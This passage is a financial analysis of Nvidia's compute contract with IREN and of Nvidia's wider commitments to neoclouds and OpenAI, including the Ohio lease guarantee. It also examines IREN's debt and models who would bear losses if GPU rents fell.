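Dependence on investors in general is a bigger problem. If investors stopped funding AI start-ups, more than a third of IREN's backlog could be in doubt, whether or not Nvidia had invested in those start-ups. Part of Microsoft's demand may depend on the same funding, because Microsoft also sells computing to AI developers.

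IREN has protected itself by asking customers to prepay, recently about half the cost of the GPUs, according to The Energy Mag. On a cluster like Nvidia's, that would be about 14 months' rent. A start-up that prepays that much wants the computing, and IREN's lenders have less to lose if the start-up fails. But the start-up may have raised the cash from investors a few months earlier. A large prepayment shows that its investors are confident in it, but not necessarily that its own customers bring in enough to pay for the GPUs.

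### Nvidia's larger commitments

The IREN contract is tiny relative to Nvidia's revenue, which was $96.2 billion in the July 2026 quarter and $115.8 billion in the October quarter. Nvidia's commitments for research computing, which probably include the contract, average about $6 billion a year from fiscal 2028 to fiscal 2031. That is a little over 1 percent of annual revenue at the October quarter's rate, and IREN's part is about 0.15 percent.

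This comparison leaves out most of Nvidia's exposure to the AI industry. Figures in the table come from Nvidia's report for July 2026 unless another date is shown.

| Commitment or holding | Amount | When Nvidia would lose money |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services for research | $29 billion | Rents fall below the contract price |
| AI cloud agreements (October) | $32 billion | Neoclouds can't find enough customers |
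| Data center leases meant for others | $20 billion | Nobody takes over the leases |
| Guarantees of neoclouds' leases | $3.5 billion | Neoclouds stop paying rent |
| Guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio site | Up to $105 billion | OpenAI defaults |
| Promises to buy shares | $25 billion | The shares lose value |
| Shares and similar holdings | About $101 billion | The shares lose value |

The $101 billion figure for shares comes from Tunguz (2026), who describes it as equity in AI start-ups and neoclouds that buy Nvidia's chips. That description is probably too broad, since Nvidia has also invested in suppliers such as Corning. Nvidia's holdings rose from about $40 billion in January to $82 billion in April. Part of the increase came from rising share prices, but Nvidia also spent $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to July, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier.

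Adding up the table would mix assets that Nvidia owns, services it will use and bills it may never have to pay. The widely reported figure of more than $170 billion, from The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, has a similar problem. Parekh breaks it into $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments and more than $7 billion invested in AI cloud providers. The $164.5 billion equals the sum of four items in the July report: the AI cloud agreements ($36 billion at the time), the leases meant for others, the neocloud lease guarantees and the Ohio guarantees.

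Nearly two-thirds of the $164.5 billion is for OpenAI, an AI developer rather than a neocloud. Nvidia's support for neoclouds totals about $67 billion. That figure excludes the IREN cloud contract, unless Nvidia counts it as an AI cloud agreement.

Nvidia has also been giving customers more time to pay. Tunguz calculates that the average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter, when customers owed Nvidia $63 billion. At 45 days they would have owed about $48 billion, so Nvidia was lending them roughly $15 billion more through vendor financing. The risk is modest, though, because Nvidia offers its longest terms, from 90 days to a year, only to investment-grade customers.

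### The Ohio guarantee

In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed part of what OpenAI will owe for a campus that affiliates of the developer SB Energy are building in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI plans to lease about 4.25 gigawatts of IT load there for 20 years. Nvidia's total liability is capped at $105 billion, about 31 times the value of the IREN contract.

Nvidia does not owe any of this yet. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease it covers begins, and the amount grows as SB Energy completes nine phases of construction. Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal 2029, which starts in early 2028. Colette Kress said in November that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and computing equipment are in progress, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

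The liability for each phase should then shrink over the 20-year lease. Nvidia guarantees only defined parts of the rent and power bills, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. The risk would probably be greatest around the time the last phases open, when the guaranteed amount is near its peak and OpenAI has many years of rent left to pay.

The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* describes the agreement as a residual value guaranty that covers data center, power and transmission costs. It works much like GPU makers' guarantees of resale value. Nvidia's loss depends on outside demand as well as on OpenAI's finances. Suppose the guaranteed value of one phase is $11.7 billion, a ninth of the cap. If OpenAI defaulted and the landlord could recover only $7 billion from another tenant, Nvidia would owe $4.7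 billion. If another AI developer were waiting for the space, Nvidia might owe little or nothing.

In return, the site will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. Kress, quoted by Peddie, estimated that each generation of equipment there could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. At a gross margin of 75 percent, the gross profit would be $113 billion to $150 billion, which is more than Nvidia's maximum possible loss on the guarantees.

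But Nvidia can't count on that profit to cover the loss. If OpenAI could not pay its rent, it would be unlikely to buy another generation of GPUs, and it might not have finished buying the first. Nvidia also has an option to support about 3.8 gigawatts more, which would add some $94 billion to its maximum exposure at the same cap per gigawatt.

The IREN contract is safer for Nvidia than its commitment to pay for buildings if OpenAI defaults. Nvidia will receive computing for the money it pays IREN, but it may have no use for the buildings.

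### If rents fall after two years

Whether Nvidia or IREN loses money when rents fall depends largely on whether Nvidia can end the contract early. In April Nvidia noted that the capacity under its cloud agreements could shrink or end early, but that applies to the agreements as a group and does not establish that Nvidia can end its contract with IREN. Under the AI cloud agreements, the right to withdraw the capacity belongs to the neocloud. Such a right would benefit IREN while rents are rising.

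Suppose, using the earlier estimates for this contract, that IREN borrows the full $1.6 billion for the equipment at 7.5 percent and repays it in five annual payments of $395 million. Running the cluster costs another $102 million a year. While Nvidia pays $680 million a year, IREN has $183 million left after running costs and loan payments.

After two years, early in 2029, IREN would still owe its lenders about $1.03 billion. If the market rent for the cluster had fallen by then to $340 million a year, half of what Nvidia pays, the lower rent would leave $238 million after running costs, $157 million less than the annual loan payment.

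The fall in rent adds up to a loss of $1.02 billion over the remaining three years. The table shows who would bear it, ignoring tax and assuming Nvidia has prepaid nothing.

| Loss over three years | Nvidia has to stay | Nvidia leaves and IREN repays the loan in full | Nvidia leaves and lenders can claim only the cluster's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1.02 billion | None | None |
| IREN's shareholders | None | $1.02 billion | $0.55 billion |
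| GPU lenders | None | None | $0.47 billion |

If Nvidia cannot leave the contract, it keeps paying $680 million a year for computing it could rent elsewhere for $340 million. Its researchers still get the cluster they wanted, so Nvidia loses only the $340 million a year it could have saved. IREN can repay the loan from Nvidia's rent even if the GPUs are worthless when the contract ends.

If Nvidia can leave without a penalty, who bears the loss depends on the terms of the GPU loan. IREN guaranteed its subsidiary's debt to Dell and may have to guarantee this loan too. If it does, it would have to find the missing $157 million a year elsewhere in the business. Without a guarantee, IREN could pay the lenders only what the cluster earns, and they would bear the shortfall.

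The lenders could also take the GPUs and sell them. If the equipment sold for a quarter of its purchase price, they would get $400 million, and more than $600 million of the loan would remain unpaid. Collecting $238 million a year for three years would be worth about $620 million in 2029, and the lenders would still have the GPUs at the end, for whatever they were then worth. The lenders would therefore do better to keep IREN running the cluster, which means they would depend on its staff, power and halls even with a claim on the GPUs.

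The example is severe, because a rent of $340 million is two-thirds below the price IREN was getting for a five-year contract in November 2026. The cluster needs to earn about $497 million a year to cover running costs and the loan, so rents could fall by half from the November level and IREN could still pay its lenders, even without Nvidia. But the cluster will be older by 2029, and customers will pay less for old GPUs than for new ones even if the market stays strong. The earlier drop in H100 rents was larger than the one in this example.

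Nvidia would also have losses outside the contract. If falling rents hurt IREN's share price, the share right would almost certainly be worthless. More importantly, IREN would have little reason to order more GPUs.

### IREN's debt and building plans

If a downturn came in early 2027, few of IREN's large contracts would have started to pay in full. At the end of September 2026, IREN had $5.8 billion of cash, including restricted cash, and net debt of $4.43 billion, which implies total debt of about $10.2 billion. Convertible notes probably make up well over half of that debt, since IREN owed $3.7 billion on them in March and sold about $3 billion more in May.

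IREN's current earnings are far too low to support this debt. Its adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items) was $66 million in the September quarter, and its net debt was about 17 times that figure annualized. The ratio should improve a great deal once the signed contracts start, because AI cloud revenue would rise from $800 million a year to more than $4 billion, but creditors are relying on data halls that IREN has yet to finish.

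IREN's finished and half-finished data centers offer some protection, because the buildings and their grid connections would still have some value if GPU prices collapsed. 金融界 gives the data centers' book value as about $6.6 billion and reports that IREN paid for them in cash and has not pledged them to lenders. IREN could borrow against them to get through a bad year, but that would leave less for its noteholders. Shareholders are paid last, so they would lose most if the data centers had to be sold cheaply.

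The company also has to find about $6 billion of the $15 billion it plans to spend by the end of June 2027. Borrowing all of it at 9 percent, the rate on the Mackenzie GPU borrowing, would cost $540 million a year in interest. At 15 percent, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds in October, it would cost $900 million a year. Raising the money by selling shares at the 6 November price would require about 277 million new shares, increasing the share count by 70 percent.

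IREN may need much less than that from lenders and shareholders. If customers prepaid half the cost of the GPUs, or 90 percent like the newest five-year customer, they would cover a large part of the gap. IREN has also fully funded the next 0.3 gigawatts of AI cloud capacity, for which it has already ordered GPUs. It could presumably postpone some later projects if it couldn't raise the money. The $6 billion gap is therefore more likely to slow IREN's growth than to bankrupt it, as long as it doesn't order equipment before it can pay for it.

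Delays could do more immediate damage. In August, IREN still expected to deliver the last two Horizon halls in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Energy Mag, but it has since postponed the ARR target that depends on them. Each month that three of the four halls stand idle holds back about $121 million of revenue from Microsoft. Interest on the loan for Microsoft's GPUs is about $18 million a month once IREN has drawn all of it.

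IREN would be worst off if a data hall is late and rents fall, because missed delivery dates can give Microsoft a right to end its contract. Microsoft had no reason to do so in November 2026, when rents were more than twice its contract price, and the delay came partly from its own request. If rents fell well below the contract price, Microsoft could use a missed date to leave or to demand a lower price. If it left, IREN would need another tenant for 76,000 GPUs in a weak market. That would hurt IREN much more than losing Nvidia, whose cluster has only about a quarter of the IT load.

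### A downturn across the industry

Optimists can point to the price outsiders are willing to pay. IREN signed its $22 million contract after September at a price more than 50 percent above Nvidia's. Nvidia did not set that price, and the customer agreed to prepay most of the GPU cost. If customers are competing for the same GPUs, Nvidia's contract is taking up capacity that others want rather than creating a market for it.

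Nvidia could also absorb heavy losses. If it lost half the value of all its shareholdings, the shares it has promised to buy, and its cloud services, AI cloud agreements and leases meant for others, and also had to pay the full $3.5 billion on neoclouds' leases, the total loss would be about $107 billion. That is roughly five months of profit at the October 2026 rate. Nvidia would pay much of it over many years, and part of it would be a fall in share prices rather than a cash cost. In the October quarter, the company returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends, most of which it could have kept in an emergency.

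One reason to worry is that profits would not stay at the October rate used in that last calculation. The Information calls Nvidia "something of a central bank" for companies that expand the market for its chips beyond the technology giants, but Nvidia cannot create money when everyone else stops lending, as a central bank can. Its money comes mainly from selling chips, and the start-ups and neoclouds that needed its help would also be cutting their orders.

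Nvidia could easily lose more from falling sales than from its guarantees. Customers other than hyperscalers bought $47.5 billion of data center products in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer. If those purchases halved, Nvidia would lose about $18 billion of gross profit every quarter, more than five times the value of the IREN contract. Falling orders also did more harm than bad loans in Lucent's collapse.

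If demand fell, Nvidia would also have to pay for parts it might not be able to use. Of the $279 billion it had promised suppliers by July 2026, $267 billion falls due by January 2029, though it can cancel or reschedule some orders. By October its commitments to suppliers had risen to $390 billion. If a crash came in 2027, most of those orders would still be outstanding, but the Ohio guarantees would not yet have taken effect. By 2030 Nvidia would have paid for nearly all the parts it had ordered by July 2026, but it could be guaranteeing several phases of OpenAI's campus.
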